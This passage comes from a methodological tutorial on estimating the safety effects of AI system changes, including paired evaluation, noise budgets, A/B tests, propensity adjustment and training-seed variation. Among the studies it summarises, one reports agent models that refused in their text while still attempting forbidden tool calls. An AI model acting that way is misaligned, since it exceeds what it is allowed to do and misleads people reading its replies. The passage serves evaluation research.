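An evaluator who collects new prompts can usually give each one to both versions of the system. A live service normally gives each prompt to only one version, chosen at random or by some other rule. The analysis needs more assumptions when the evaluator has less control over the assignment.

### Both versions answer every prompt

A paired design has no confounding or overlap problems, so an honest regression forest on the paired differences $D_i$ is enough to estimate conditional effects. The `regression_forest` function in the grf package fits one.

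An evaluator could instead list the 4,000 responses in the running example separately and fit a causal forest. The honest split must then keep the two responses to each prompt together. Otherwise, the forest could use one response to choose the groups and the other to estimate the effects, and an unusually risky prompt would influence both steps.

Medical researchers can't use this design because a treatment changes the patient. Some trials give each patient both treatments in turn, but the first may have lasting effects, and the illness may change in the meantime. Sida Wang points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that nobody can undo a treatment to get a second independent result. A language model's weights stay the same when it answers a prompt, so one response doesn't affect the next unless the system stores it.

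Even a paired design does not show how the two versions' random responses are jointly distributed. A risky prompt from the first section draws a harmful response 60% of the time under the old version and 30% under the new one. If the evaluator collects one independent response from each version, the result will go from harmful to safe 42% of the time and from safe to harmful 12%. Because the two responses are drawn separately, these figures do not show what the new version would have produced in a particular conversation where the old version gave a harmful response. The harm rates of 60% and 30% are compatible with an instruction that prevents harm in 30% of conversations and never causes it, and also with one that prevents it in 60% and causes it in 30%.

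Sampling more responses would make the estimates of both rates more precise, but it would not settle this question. Average, conditional and subgroup effects depend only on the difference between the rates, so the answer does not affect them. But the evaluator should not describe the 2% of prompts that went from safe to harmful in the running example as the share of conversations that the instruction made worse.

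Both versions must also start from the same point. *The Replay Gap* (2026) studies AI agents, which complete a task in many steps, and finds that recorded runs poorly predict what would happen if a different model took over partway through. The new model's actions would lead to situations the recording does not contain. The evaluator can instead run each version of the agent on every task from the beginning and compare the final outcomes.

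### More responses or more prompts

The variance of the paired difference is the sum of data noise and prediction noise:

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[D\mid\text{prompt}]\bigr)}_{\sigma^2_{\text{data}}}+\underbrace{E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(D\mid\text{prompt})\bigr]}_{\sigma^2_{\text{pred}}}.$$

With $n$ prompts and $K$ independent responses per prompt from each version, the standard error is

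$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pred}}/K}{n}}.$$

Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise is usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise, so prediction noise typically made up at least 80% of the variance. On a software engineering benchmark, the ratio was about one to six for two training runs that began from the same model, so prediction noise made up about 97% of the variance. This pair is probably the closest match to a system change, where the two versions are also closely related.

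The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. In a safety evaluation, averaging several responses to each prompt at the temperature users experience reduces prediction noise without changing the expected harmful rate. Lowering the temperature can change that rate, so it is not a good way to reduce noise.

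All of these measurements come from tests of correctness, so an evaluator should measure the noise in safety scores directly. This requires only two responses per version on a sample of prompts. For yes/no scores, a version's prediction variance is half the share of prompts on which its two responses get different scores. If that share were 7% for the old version and 4.7% for the new one, the combined prediction variance would be 0.058, or two thirds of the running example's total of 0.0875. Estimating the noise by comparing overall scores from repeated runs is much less reliable. In Wang's example with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times that of the prompt-by-prompt estimate.

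If two thirds of the variance is prediction noise, the standard error for a group changes as follows:

| Responses per prompt from each version | Standard error with 100 prompts (points) | Standard error if the extra responses go to new prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.7 | 0 |

Ten responses per prompt and version cut the standard error from 3.0 points to 1.9, but no number of responses can reduce it below 1.7. Repeated responses therefore do not replace more prompts. They are useful when prompts are expensive to write. If a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as collecting and judging one pair of responses, the most economical number of responses is

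$$K=\sqrt{c\;\sigma^2_{\text{pred}}/\sigma^2_{\text{data}}}.$$

With $c = 8$ and twice as much prediction variance as data variance, the evaluator should collect four responses per version for each prompt.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for planning an evaluation before any data exist. The variance of the paired difference between similar models is often close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's score. This is because most questions are either easy or hard for a given model. A Beta$(p,1-p)$ distribution describes this pattern well, and implies that half of each model's variance of $p(1-p)$ is prediction noise. The two models' noise adds up to $p(1-p)$, while most of the variation in difficulty cancels because the same questions are hard for both. For the old version's harmful rate of 10%, the rule gives 0.09, close to the running example's 0.0875.

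### Random assignment of live traffic

A set of written prompts may not represent how people use a system, and some outcomes depend on what a user does next, such as rephrasing a request after a refusal. To study these outcomes, a developer can use a coin flip to assign each live conversation to one of the two versions and record the result. This method assumes that the version used in one conversation does not affect the outcome of another, which can be false if conversations share a memory or cache.

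Randomisation removes confounding, but each prompt now gets only one response. The table compares designs with the same number of responses, using the rates of harmful responses from the running example. Each group contains 5% of the prompts, and the last row assumes that two thirds of the paired variance is prediction noise.

| Design with 4,000 responses | Different prompts | Standard error, all prompts (points) | Standard error, one group (points) |
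|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions answer every prompt | 2,000 | 0.66 | 3.0 |
| Coin flip | 4,000 | 0.83 | 3.7 |
| 10% of prompts go to the new version | 4,000 | 1.20 | 5.4 |
| Coin flip, with perfect knowledge of each prompt's risk | 4,000 | 0.60 | 2.7 |

Assigning each prompt to one version by coin flip takes 57% more responses than a paired design, where both versions answer every prompt, for the same precision. Developers often release a new version to a small share of users first, which is sensible for safety but makes the comparison less precise. A 10% share requires about twice as many responses as a coin flip.

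The bigger difficulty is finding the relevant conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request. Matching the precision of 2,000 paired prompts would then take about 6,300 harmful requests, or about 6.3 million conversations. The filter must select conversations using only the user's opening prompt. If it also used the responses, the new version's refusals could change which conversations were selected, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

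Since the propensity is known, an outcome model is not needed to avoid bias, but it can reduce noise. Technology companies commonly do this with CUPED, which uses behaviour from before an experiment to predict outcomes during it. Pankratev and Arora (2026), in *CUPED on Steroids*, add several past values and the hour of the day to the prediction, and use cross-fitting so that overfitting does not exaggerate the noise reduction. They also derive an upper limit on how much any such adjustment can reduce the variance.

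Prediction noise sets such a ceiling for AI responses, because no feature of a prompt can predict the random part of a response. The last row of the table shows the best possible result, a standard error of 0.60 points instead of 0.83. This is slightly better than the paired design because the 4,000 responses cover twice as many prompts. A real model would reduce the standard error far less. If the recorded features explained a fifth of the relevant differences between prompts, it would fall only to 0.79.

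*Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) proves that when an experiment tests several new versions at once, the adjustment is most precise if it uses the predictor's average across all the versions, even when comparing only two of them.

### Logs in which another rule picks the version

In ordinary deployment logs, a router, the user's subscription or the release date usually determines which version answers. Before adjusting for this, the evaluator should check whether the logged prompts can be rerun with both versions. That would turn the logs into a paired design, and it is safe even for dangerous requests because no user receives the responses. Adjustment is for cases where rerunning is impossible, for example because the old version is no longer available, privacy rules forbid it, or the outcome is the user's reaction.

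The router from the first section sends 90% of hard prompts and 10% of easy ones to the new version. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the logs would on average contain:

| | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | Harmful rate in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 81 harmful out of 900 | 1 harmful out of 100 | 8.2% |
| Old version | 18 harmful out of 100 | 18 harmful out of 900 | 3.6% |

Dividing by the propensity corrects the comparison. Each of the old version's responses to a hard prompt counts ten times, so its 18 harmful responses to hard prompts represent 180 among all 1,000 hard prompts. Its 18 harmful responses to easy prompts represent 20. The total is 200 out of 2,000, or 10%. The same calculation for the new version gives 90 + 10 = 100, or 5%. The estimated effect is therefore a fall of 5 percentage points, which matches the true effect.

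Logs rarely label prompts as hard or easy, so double machine learning predicts the propensity and the rates of harmful responses from the recorded features. This works as long as those features capture whatever the router used to assign prompts to versions.

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, tested this kind of adjustment on SPROUT, a dataset in which 13 models answered 44,241 prompts. They hid all but one response to each prompt to imitate a router's logs, then trained routers on the remaining data to choose a model for each new prompt. When cost didn't matter, a router that ignored how the remaining responses had been selected scored 66.9. Routers based on causal adjustments scored between 83.3 and 85.0, and one trained on all the responses scored 86.0.

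The benefit of the doubly robust score itself was less clear. Fitting a separate outcome model for each language model scored 83.3, and a comparable method using doubly robust scores reached 83.5. The test was also easier than most real logs, because the simulated router chose at random with only a mild preference for models that answered the prompt well. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, every model had at least a 3% chance of being chosen for any given prompt. The test measured the quality of routing decisions, not whether confidence intervals for the effects would be accurate.

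### Rules that leave no overlap

As a router becomes more predictable, fewer responses remain for the comparison. The table shows this for 2,000 logged prompts when the adjustment uses the correct propensities and harmful rates.

| Hard prompts sent to the new version, and easy ones to the old | Standard error of the average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 50% (coin flip) | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 2.9 |
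| 99% | 6.3 |
| 100% | No estimate possible |

If 99% of hard prompts go to the new version, the old version answers only about ten of them, and each counts 100 times. There is a 14% chance that none of those ten responses is harmful, which would make the old version appear perfectly safe on hard prompts. If all hard prompts go to the new version, software may still produce an estimate if its propensity model predicts 98%, but the outcome model would have to extrapolate from the old version's responses to easy prompts.

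Safety systems often use rules like this. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that detect risky biology requests to Fable 5, one of the company's Claude models. When a classifier fires, a less capable model, Opus 5, responds instead. Logs of user conversations would therefore contain little evidence of how Fable 5 would have answered the requests where its behaviour matters most.

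If a router chooses the version by comparing a score with a fixed cut-off, the evaluator can compare prompts just above and just below it. The two sets should be very similar, so a jump in the harmful rate at the cut-off suggests that the version affects the rate. This comparison measures the effect only for borderline prompts. A developer who expects to need to compare the versions could send a small random share of prompts to the other version, if this is safe.

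If paying users get the new version and free users get the old one, including subscription tier among the features removes all overlap. Leaving it out restores overlap but requires assuming that, for prompts with the same recorded features, paying and free users are equally likely to get a harmful response from a given version.

When the release date determines which version answers a prompt, comparing the weeks before and after the release assumes that nothing else changed. But a new way of getting around safety training might spread in the same week. A useful check is to apply the same analysis to two periods before the release, when the old version answered every prompt. If there appears to be an effect, the harmful rate was already changing for other reasons.

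### Reasons that the features miss

Even with good overlap, a router may respond to something that the features do not capture. Suppose two kinds of user send prompts with the same recorded features, and persistent attackers draw harmful responses 16 points more often than other users, whichever version answers. If attackers send 70% of the new version's prompts and 30% of the old version's, the bias is

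$$(0.70-0.30)\times 16 = 6.4 \text{ points}.$$

A true fall of 5 points would look like a rise of 1.4. An evaluator can use the same formula to calculate how strong a missing reason would have to be to reverse a result. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen and colleagues say it is still largely an open question how to adapt such sensitivity analyses to language model evaluation.

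They also leave open whether adjusting for the prompt and the logged context removes confounding. A single response depends only on the model's complete input, its settings and chance. The complete input includes the conversation history, any retrieved documents and anything stored about the user. If the evaluator could adjust for all of this, how the router chose a version would not confound the comparison, because a persistent attacker can affect the response only through the input.

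In practice, an evaluator adjusts for a summary of the input, such as an embedding, which may miss the wording that makes an attack work. Adjustment is therefore most convincing when the logs preserve the complete input, but this is also when the evaluator can most easily run the prompts again on both versions and avoid the need for adjustment. If the outcome is the user's reaction, even the complete input is not enough, because users may react differently to the same response.

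Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, give an example of a cautious analysis of logs. They studied programs that automatically rewrite prompts to improve a model's accuracy. In their main analysis, they used 2,095 revisions to test whether particular kinds of edit helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They weighted the revisions by propensities estimated from features of the earlier prompt, such as its length.

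Of 60 combinations of edit and task type, 11 had p-values below 0.05, compared with about three expected by chance. Only two remained significant after correcting for the false discovery rate. On tasks that involve following a sequence of steps, adding redundant information was associated with a 6.0-point drop in accuracy, and adding prompts to self-monitor was associated with a 6.2-point rise.

Gong and Wen describe these results as associations because the logs omit some of the reasons for the edits. The programs tend to add reasoning instructions after a prompt has failed, so these edits may look worse than they are. System changes can have the same problem, since developers often add safety instructions in response to a wave of harmful requests. The weighting changed the estimates by 1.8 points on average, and a factor missing from the logs could plausibly change them by as much.

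Developers can make later analysis easier by recording the router's probabilities when it makes each choice. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to reconstruct them from the logs of a health coaching system. The reconstructed probabilities had an average calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) of 5 percentage points for the choice of conversational style and almost 16 for the choice of tool.

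A small randomised experiment is another solution. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine three sources of data: a large set of logs, a small experiment that overrides the usual choice of model, and new responses from each model to stored inputs. They prove that the experiment and the new responses are enough to identify how well each model performs. The logs only make the estimates more precise. This suggests that a developer with millions of logged conversations should still randomise a few thousand.

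### Unjudged responses and different users

Logs may also lack outcomes for many responses. Frauen and colleagues warn that people are less likely to rate especially difficult or long examples. And the developer may care about a different population from the one in the logs, such as users in a country where the product is about to launch.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to correct for both problems at once. They estimate the average error of a prediction model, but the same formula can estimate a version's harmful rate. Combine the logged prompts with a sample of prompts from the target population, for which no outcomes exist. Let $R_i=1$ for a logged prompt and 0 for a target prompt, and let $J_i=1$ if someone has judged the response. The estimate is

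$$\hat\psi=\frac{1}{n\hat\rho}\sum_i\left[\frac{R_iJ_i}{\hat q(X_i)}\,\hat g(X_i)\,\bigl(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i)\bigr)+(1-R_i)\,\hat\mu(X_i)\right].$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is the share of the combined sample that comes from the target sample, and $\hat\mu$ predicts the harmful rate from the judged responses. For a prompt with given features, $\hat g$ estimates the probability that it comes from the target sample, and $\hat q$ estimates the probability that it comes from the logs and has a judged response. The second term averages the predictions over the target prompts. The first term corrects these predictions using the judged responses, giving more weight to kinds of prompt that are common in the target population or that people rarely judge. To compare two versions in a router's logs, the evaluator would estimate each version's rate separately and include in $\hat q$ the probability that the router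 sends the prompt to that version.

Suppose 90% of a version's logged prompts are in English and 10% are in Hindi, while the new market will have equal numbers of each. Of the version's responses, 4% of those in English and 12% of those in Hindi are harmful. People have judged 20% of the English responses but only 5% of the Hindi ones.

| Calculation | Estimated harmful rate in the new market |
|---|---|
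| Judged responses as they are | 4.2% |
| Correct only for which responses people judged | 4.8% |
| Correct only for the different mix of languages | 5.6% |
| Correct for both | 8.0% |

Only the last figure is right. Each judged Hindi response counts 36 times as much as a judged English one, so the estimate would be imprecise unless the logs were large.

The method relies on four assumptions, and the data cannot confirm the first two. Among prompts with the same features, whether a response is judged must be unrelated to whether it is harmful. The harmful rate for given features must also be the same in both populations. The other two assumptions are that every kind of logged prompt has some chance of being judged and that no kind is vastly more common in the target population than in the logs.

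Ulichney and Coston tested the method with records from a database of over 200,000 intensive care admissions. They trained a model on patients from one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. They used simulated outcomes so that they could check the estimates. At all three hospitals, their estimator was less biased than simple weighting and methods that corrected for only one problem. In further simulations, they violated each assumption in turn. When a hidden variable affected both the outcomes and which of them were recorded, every method became more biased as the violation grew.

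### Existing applications to AI systems

Researchers have begun to use double machine learning to evaluate language models, mostly to estimate average scores. Many leaderboards rank models by asking people which of two responses they prefer. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) uses doubly robust scores to compute such rankings when the chance that people compare two models depends on the prompt. The method can also use an AI judge's predictions and correct for the judge's errors with human ratings. It assumes that every pair of models has some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt, and that the choice of which pair to compare depends only on the prompt.

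The closest application to conditional effects of a system change is a study of prompt choice, *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026). It used CausalForestDML, the causal forest in the EconML package, to predict which instructions would work best for each query. The model Qwen2.5-14B answered 185 mathematics queries under each of 201 prompts, giving 37,185 scored responses. Two similar datasets covered data visualisation (102 queries and 201 prompts) and data analysis (164 queries and 160 prompts).

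The treatment was the prompt's embedding, reduced to between 10 and 30 numbers. Chen and colleagues compared the forest with a predictive model with no causal adjustment, and measured how well each model ranked prompts on new data. On their scale, 0 means no relation to the true ranking and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Task | Without causal adjustment | Causal forest |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.044 | 0.061 |
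| Data visualisation | 0.098 | 0.128 |
| Data analysis | 0.135 | 0.151 |

The forest did better on all three tasks, but its rankings were only weakly related to the true ones. Every query appeared with every prompt, so there was little or no confounding to remove, and the improvement may come from separating the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the query, which makes the effect easier to learn. The 37,185 responses contain only 185 different queries, which limits what a forest can learn about how effects vary between queries.

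Chen and colleagues then used the forest to search for better prompts. On 300 new mathematics queries, the chosen prompts reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for a simple human-written prompt and 89.3% for the best competing method. The lead over that method is only two queries. In data analysis, the chosen prompts beat the human-written prompt by a wider margin, 65.3% to 54.0%, but that test had only 90 queries.

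No published safety evaluation appears to have used an honest causal forest to estimate how a system change affects different prompts, so the evidence that the method would work is indirect. It comes from theorems, from simulations based on medicine, education and marketing, and from studies of language models that measure accuracy or preferences. None of it shows whether a forest's confidence intervals have the right coverage when harmful responses are rare.

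Evaluators could test this by taking a large paired evaluation with many responses per prompt and hiding one version's responses to each prompt according to a realistic routing rule. They could then apply double machine learning and a causal forest to the remaining data and compare the estimates with the paired results. Repeating this on many random samples of prompts would show how often the intervals contain the effect measured in the full data.

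## Whether a system change is one well-defined treatment

Random assignment and paired designs both remove confounding. Neither ensures that "the new version" refers to a single treatment, or that a prompt's result depends only on the version that answered it. An evaluator who writes $Y_i(1)$ for a prompt's result under the new version has already assumed both. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, trace the combined assumption to the statistician Donald Rubin and separate its two parts:

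- *No hidden versions that matter.* The treatment takes only one form, or all its forms lead to the same outcome.
- *No interference.* The treatment of one unit does not affect the outcome of another.

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates hidden versions of a treatment with a patient who would survive a heart transplant by one surgeon but die after one by another. The effect of a transplant on this patient is undefined until someone specifies the surgeon. A system change has the same problem if its safety instruction can be worded in many ways or its training recipe can produce many different models.

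Write $Y_i(w,k)$ for the result of prompt $i$ when the system change is present ($w=1$) or absent ($w=0$) in form $k$. Hidden versions are harmless if

$$Y_i(w,k)=Y_i(w,k')\quad\text{for every pair of forms } k \text{ and } k'.$$

If this condition fails, VanderWeele and Hernan show that a randomised comparison still estimates a real effect, averaged over the forms the study used. Suppose one wording of the instruction in the running example lowers the harmful rate by 8 points and another lowers it by 2. An evaluator who uses each wording on a random half of the prompts would estimate a fall of 5 points, but a developer who ships the weaker wording would get a fall of only 2.

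Hidden versions of a treatment can also look like subgroup effects. If a developer translates an instruction into each prompt's language, and the Hindi translation is weaker than the English version, a causal forest may correctly find a smaller effect on Hindi prompts. The difference is real for that deployment, but rewriting the Hindi sentence might remove it.

### Wording and meaning

An evaluator who tests the exact system prompt that the developer will ship does not need to consider other wordings. Wording does matter for a broader claim, such as "telling the model to refuse harmful requests makes it safer", because an instruction's length, tone and choice of words could each affect the responses, as could its meaning.

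Some tests change one detail of a prompt and attribute any change in the answer to that detail. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment because it combines the intended change with incidental changes in the text. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers. Because the two rates are similar, the gender-swap result does not show that the model was sensitive to gender in particular.

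Yang and colleagues therefore propose comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. The shares should be similar because larger paraphrases change more answers. For one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase grew from 5% to 60% of the text.

They used this comparison to re-examine MedPerturb, a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. The new analysis covered four kinds of edit, three yes/no questions about care, two Llama models and five ways of measuring change, or 120 tests in total. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five concerned the smaller model's response to more expressive language, and none concerned gender.

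Repeated sampling would not have been enough without the paraphrases. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed more than prediction noise could explain, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. An evaluator who measured only prediction noise could therefore mistake an effect of wording for an effect of meaning.

The method can detect real effects. Yang and colleagues also asked two Qwen3 models whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, clearly more than a paraphrase did, but it rarely changed the final answer. With the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

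A non-significant result is weaker evidence because some paraphrases alter the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect. The medical datasets were also small. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret such results as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, not as proof that the edit has no effect.

For a system prompt, the equivalent comparison is a third version that contains neutral text of the same length as the safety instruction. Suppose this neutral text changes the result for 8% of prompts in the running example, half in each direction. The instruction changes 9%, so counting changed results would suggest that it does little more than any added text. But the neutral text has an average effect of zero, while the instruction lowers the harmful rate by 5 points. Average effects are therefore the better comparison, because they take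 account of direction.

Comparing the safety instruction with neutral text shows whether the instruction has an effect beyond that of adding text, but a claim about safety instructions in general also requires testing several wordings. If the effect varies a lot between wordings, an estimate based on only a few of them will be imprecise, even if each is tested on many prompts.

### The same instruction on different models

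Even an instruction with fixed wording can have very different effects on different models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models as agents that could call tools, such as a function that retrieves patient records. The requests covered six fields, including medicine, finance and law, and used known techniques for getting around safety training. They tested each model under three system prompts: a neutral one, one with an added safety instruction and one with added encouragement to use tools. They measured whether the model attempted a forbidden tool call.

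| Model | Neutral | Safety instruction | Tool encouragement | Range (points) | Reduction from safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% | 21 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% | 57 | 61% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% | 33 | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% | 29 | 22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% | 39 | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% | 45 | 48% |

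The choice of system prompt moved the rate of forbidden calls by 21 points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's safety comes mostly from its training, while GPT-5.2's depends heavily on the prompt. The ranking changes if we measure the safety instruction's effect as a proportion of each model's forbidden calls. The instruction removed about three quarters of Claude's, a larger share than for any other model, but Claude's rate without the instruction was only 20%.

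Encouraging DeepSeek to use tools reduced its forbidden calls from 79% to 50%, while the same text increased them for the other five models. Most of the reduction came from DeepSeek using tools less often. The share of runs in which it called no tools rose from 7% to 35%, and Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why.

The effect also depends on which outcome is measured. Even with the safety instruction in place, the six models produced 219 runs in which the model refused the request in its text but attempted the forbidden call. An evaluator who read only the text would have counted these runs as safe.

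The study used only one wording for each condition, so it can't separate the effect of a safety instruction's meaning from that of its wording. The main differences are more than noise. The three repeated runs of each setup were not independent, but when Cartagena and Teixeira kept one run per setup, the safety instruction still had a significant effect on all six models.

An effect is therefore specific to both the system change and the base model. In the running example, the fall of 5 points would be the effect of adding one instruction to one model. If the developer later replaces the model and keeps the instruction, the old estimate is a reasonable guess at the new effect, which has not been measured.

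### This checkpoint or this training method

Fine-tuning adds another source of variation. A training program makes random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the *random seed* determines them. Running the same recipe with a different seed produces a different *checkpoint*, or saved set of model weights. An evaluator could ask either of two questions:

- Is this checkpoint safer than the old model?
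- Does this training method make models safer?

A developer who wants to release one trained checkpoint needs to estimate the effect of that checkpoint. The checkpoint is a single fixed treatment and the prompts are the units, so everything in the earlier sections about paired differences applies. A researcher who recommends the training method to others needs to estimate its effect across the models it could produce. Each training run is one draw from those models, so the training runs are the units.

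A training seed differs from a *sampling seed*, which controls the random choice of words when a finished model responds. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of sampling seed and temperature. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one verdict (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Collecting more responses averages out the part of this variation that comes from sampling seeds, which is prediction noise. It does not average out variation from the training seed, because all the responses come from the same weights.

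Training seeds can matter a great deal. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, using five seeds for each combination. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Fine-tuning still made the models substantially more harmful on average for every combination of model and dataset, so the direction of the effect was much more reliable than its size.

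Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this variation across 150 models with one billion parameters each. They started from models that another project had trained from scratch, three on each of 25 sets of pretraining data, and gave two copies of each model the same safety training with different seeds. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 11% to 37% for the last one.

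The estimated average for a pretraining dataset had a standard error of 3.44 points when based on one model, and 1.99 when based on three models from separate pretraining runs. Most system changes start from an existing model, so only the later training varies. If later training accounts for 19 of the 51 percentage points of variance not due to the data, the standard deviation from later training is about 2 points.

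### Three seeds are three replications

Suppose the system change in the running example is a round of fine-tuning instead of an instruction. The evaluator trains three checkpoints with different seeds and tests each on the same 2,000 prompts. The three estimates of the fall average 5 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

Treating all 6,000 paired differences as independent would give a 95% interval from −5.7 to −4.3 points. This is far too narrow for a claim about the method. The correct interval uses one estimate per run:

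$$\bar\tau\pm t_{R-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt R},$$

where $R$ is the number of runs, $\bar\tau$ is their average effect and $s$ is the standard deviation between them. The multiplier $t_{R-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution, and it is large when there are few runs because so little data is available to estimate $s$. The table treats the 2,000 prompts as fixed and assumes that the effects of different runs are roughly normally distributed.

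| Training runs | Multiplier | 95% interval for the method's effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | No interval possible |
| 2 | 12.7 | −23.0 to +13.0 |
| 3 | 4.3 | −10.0 to 0.0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | −7.5 to −2.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −6.4 to −3.6 |

With three runs, the interval is almost seven times as wide as the naive one. Testing each checkpoint on 200,000 prompts would hardly narrow it, because the differences between runs would remain. Two more training runs would halve its width.

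The same limit applies to subgroup effects and causal forests. If one of the three checkpoints happens to handle long Hindi prompts badly, a forest may find that pattern in the pooled data. Honest splitting by prompt would not reveal that the pattern comes from a single run, because the same checkpoint answered prompts in both halves. To support a claim about the method, the evaluator needs to estimate the effect on long Hindi prompts separately for each run and check whether the estimates are similar.

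Extra runs also help a developer who will release only one checkpoint, because they give the developer several to choose from. But a developer who trains five checkpoints and releases the one with the lowest harmful rate should test it again on fresh prompts. Its low rate may be partly luck, as with a subgroup chosen for its extreme result.

### What 357 fine-tuned models can show

The multilingual study by Hawkins and colleagues from the first section includes 357 models, but only three training runs for each combination of base model, language and training setting. Its main design combined six base models, nine fine-tuning languages, three seeds and two lengths of training, which makes 324 fine-tuned models. The rest are 27 models fine-tuned with a weaker training setting and the six original models.

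The effects varied widely between base models. The table shows how often three of the smallest models complied with harmful requests in English. The two settings differ in how strongly the weights added by fine-tuning alter the model.

| Base model | Fine-tuning language | Before | Weaker setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% | 36.8% | 72.0% |
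| | Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| | Portuguese | 34.5% | 42.1% | 49.5% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% |
| | Portuguese | 83.2% | 68.6% | 72.5% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% |

The figures for fine-tuned models are averages over three seeds, and the tables do not give the spread between seeds. Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, which used a similar model and the same 440 requests, implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 4 points. If the standard deviation were the same here, then with three seeds a change from the original model would have to be about 10 points to be statistically significant, and a difference between two fine-tuning languages would have to be about 9 points.

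By this standard, all three increases for Gemma at the stronger setting are clear, and so is the difference in direction between Gemma, which became more compliant, and Qwen, which became less compliant. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that Qwen's fall reflects a general loss of quality, since Qwen also complied with fewer harmless requests. Llama's 3.9-point rise after fine-tuning in English could easily be due to the choice of seeds, as could the 6.5-point gap between English and Portuguese for Gemma.

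Agreement across languages is further evidence that harmless fine-tuning weakens Gemma-3-1B's safety. The model became much more compliant after fine-tuning in eight of the nine languages, and those eight averages come from 24 training runs. This claim is therefore much better supported than any ranking of the languages.

Different training settings also create hidden versions of a treatment. For Gemma, fine-tuning in Portuguese caused a smaller rise than fine-tuning in English at the weaker setting and a larger one at the stronger setting. For the Llama model fine-tuned in Hindi, compliance with Hindi requests rose from 23.0% to 25.3% at the weaker setting but fell to 13.7% at the stronger one. "Fine-tuning in Hindi" therefore may not have a definite effect, even on one model, unless the description includes the setting.

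Each language also comes with a particular translation. Native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training data inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language. After a reviewer found the first Hindi translation poor, Hawkins and colleagues added an instruction to avoid English words and used it to produce the Hindi data. With only one translated dataset per language, the three seeds measure how much the results vary between training runs on that dataset, but not how much a different Hindi dataset would change the results.

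For claims about languages in general, the language is the unit of analysis, and there are only nine. Hawkins and colleagues tested whether safety changed more after fine-tuning in languages with a larger presence online. For requests in the fine-tuning language, the rank correlation was 0.84 for Llama-3.2-1B (p = 0.005) and 0.70 for Gemma-3-1B (p = 0.035). Neither result quite meets the Bonferroni threshold of p < 0.0042 for the 12 such tests across six models and two kinds of evaluation.

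A developer who plans to fine-tune a small model in Portuguese should conclude from this study that the change could make the model much less safe, and should test the finished checkpoint in both English and Portuguese. The study is much less useful for predicting the size of the effect.

### When one run affects another

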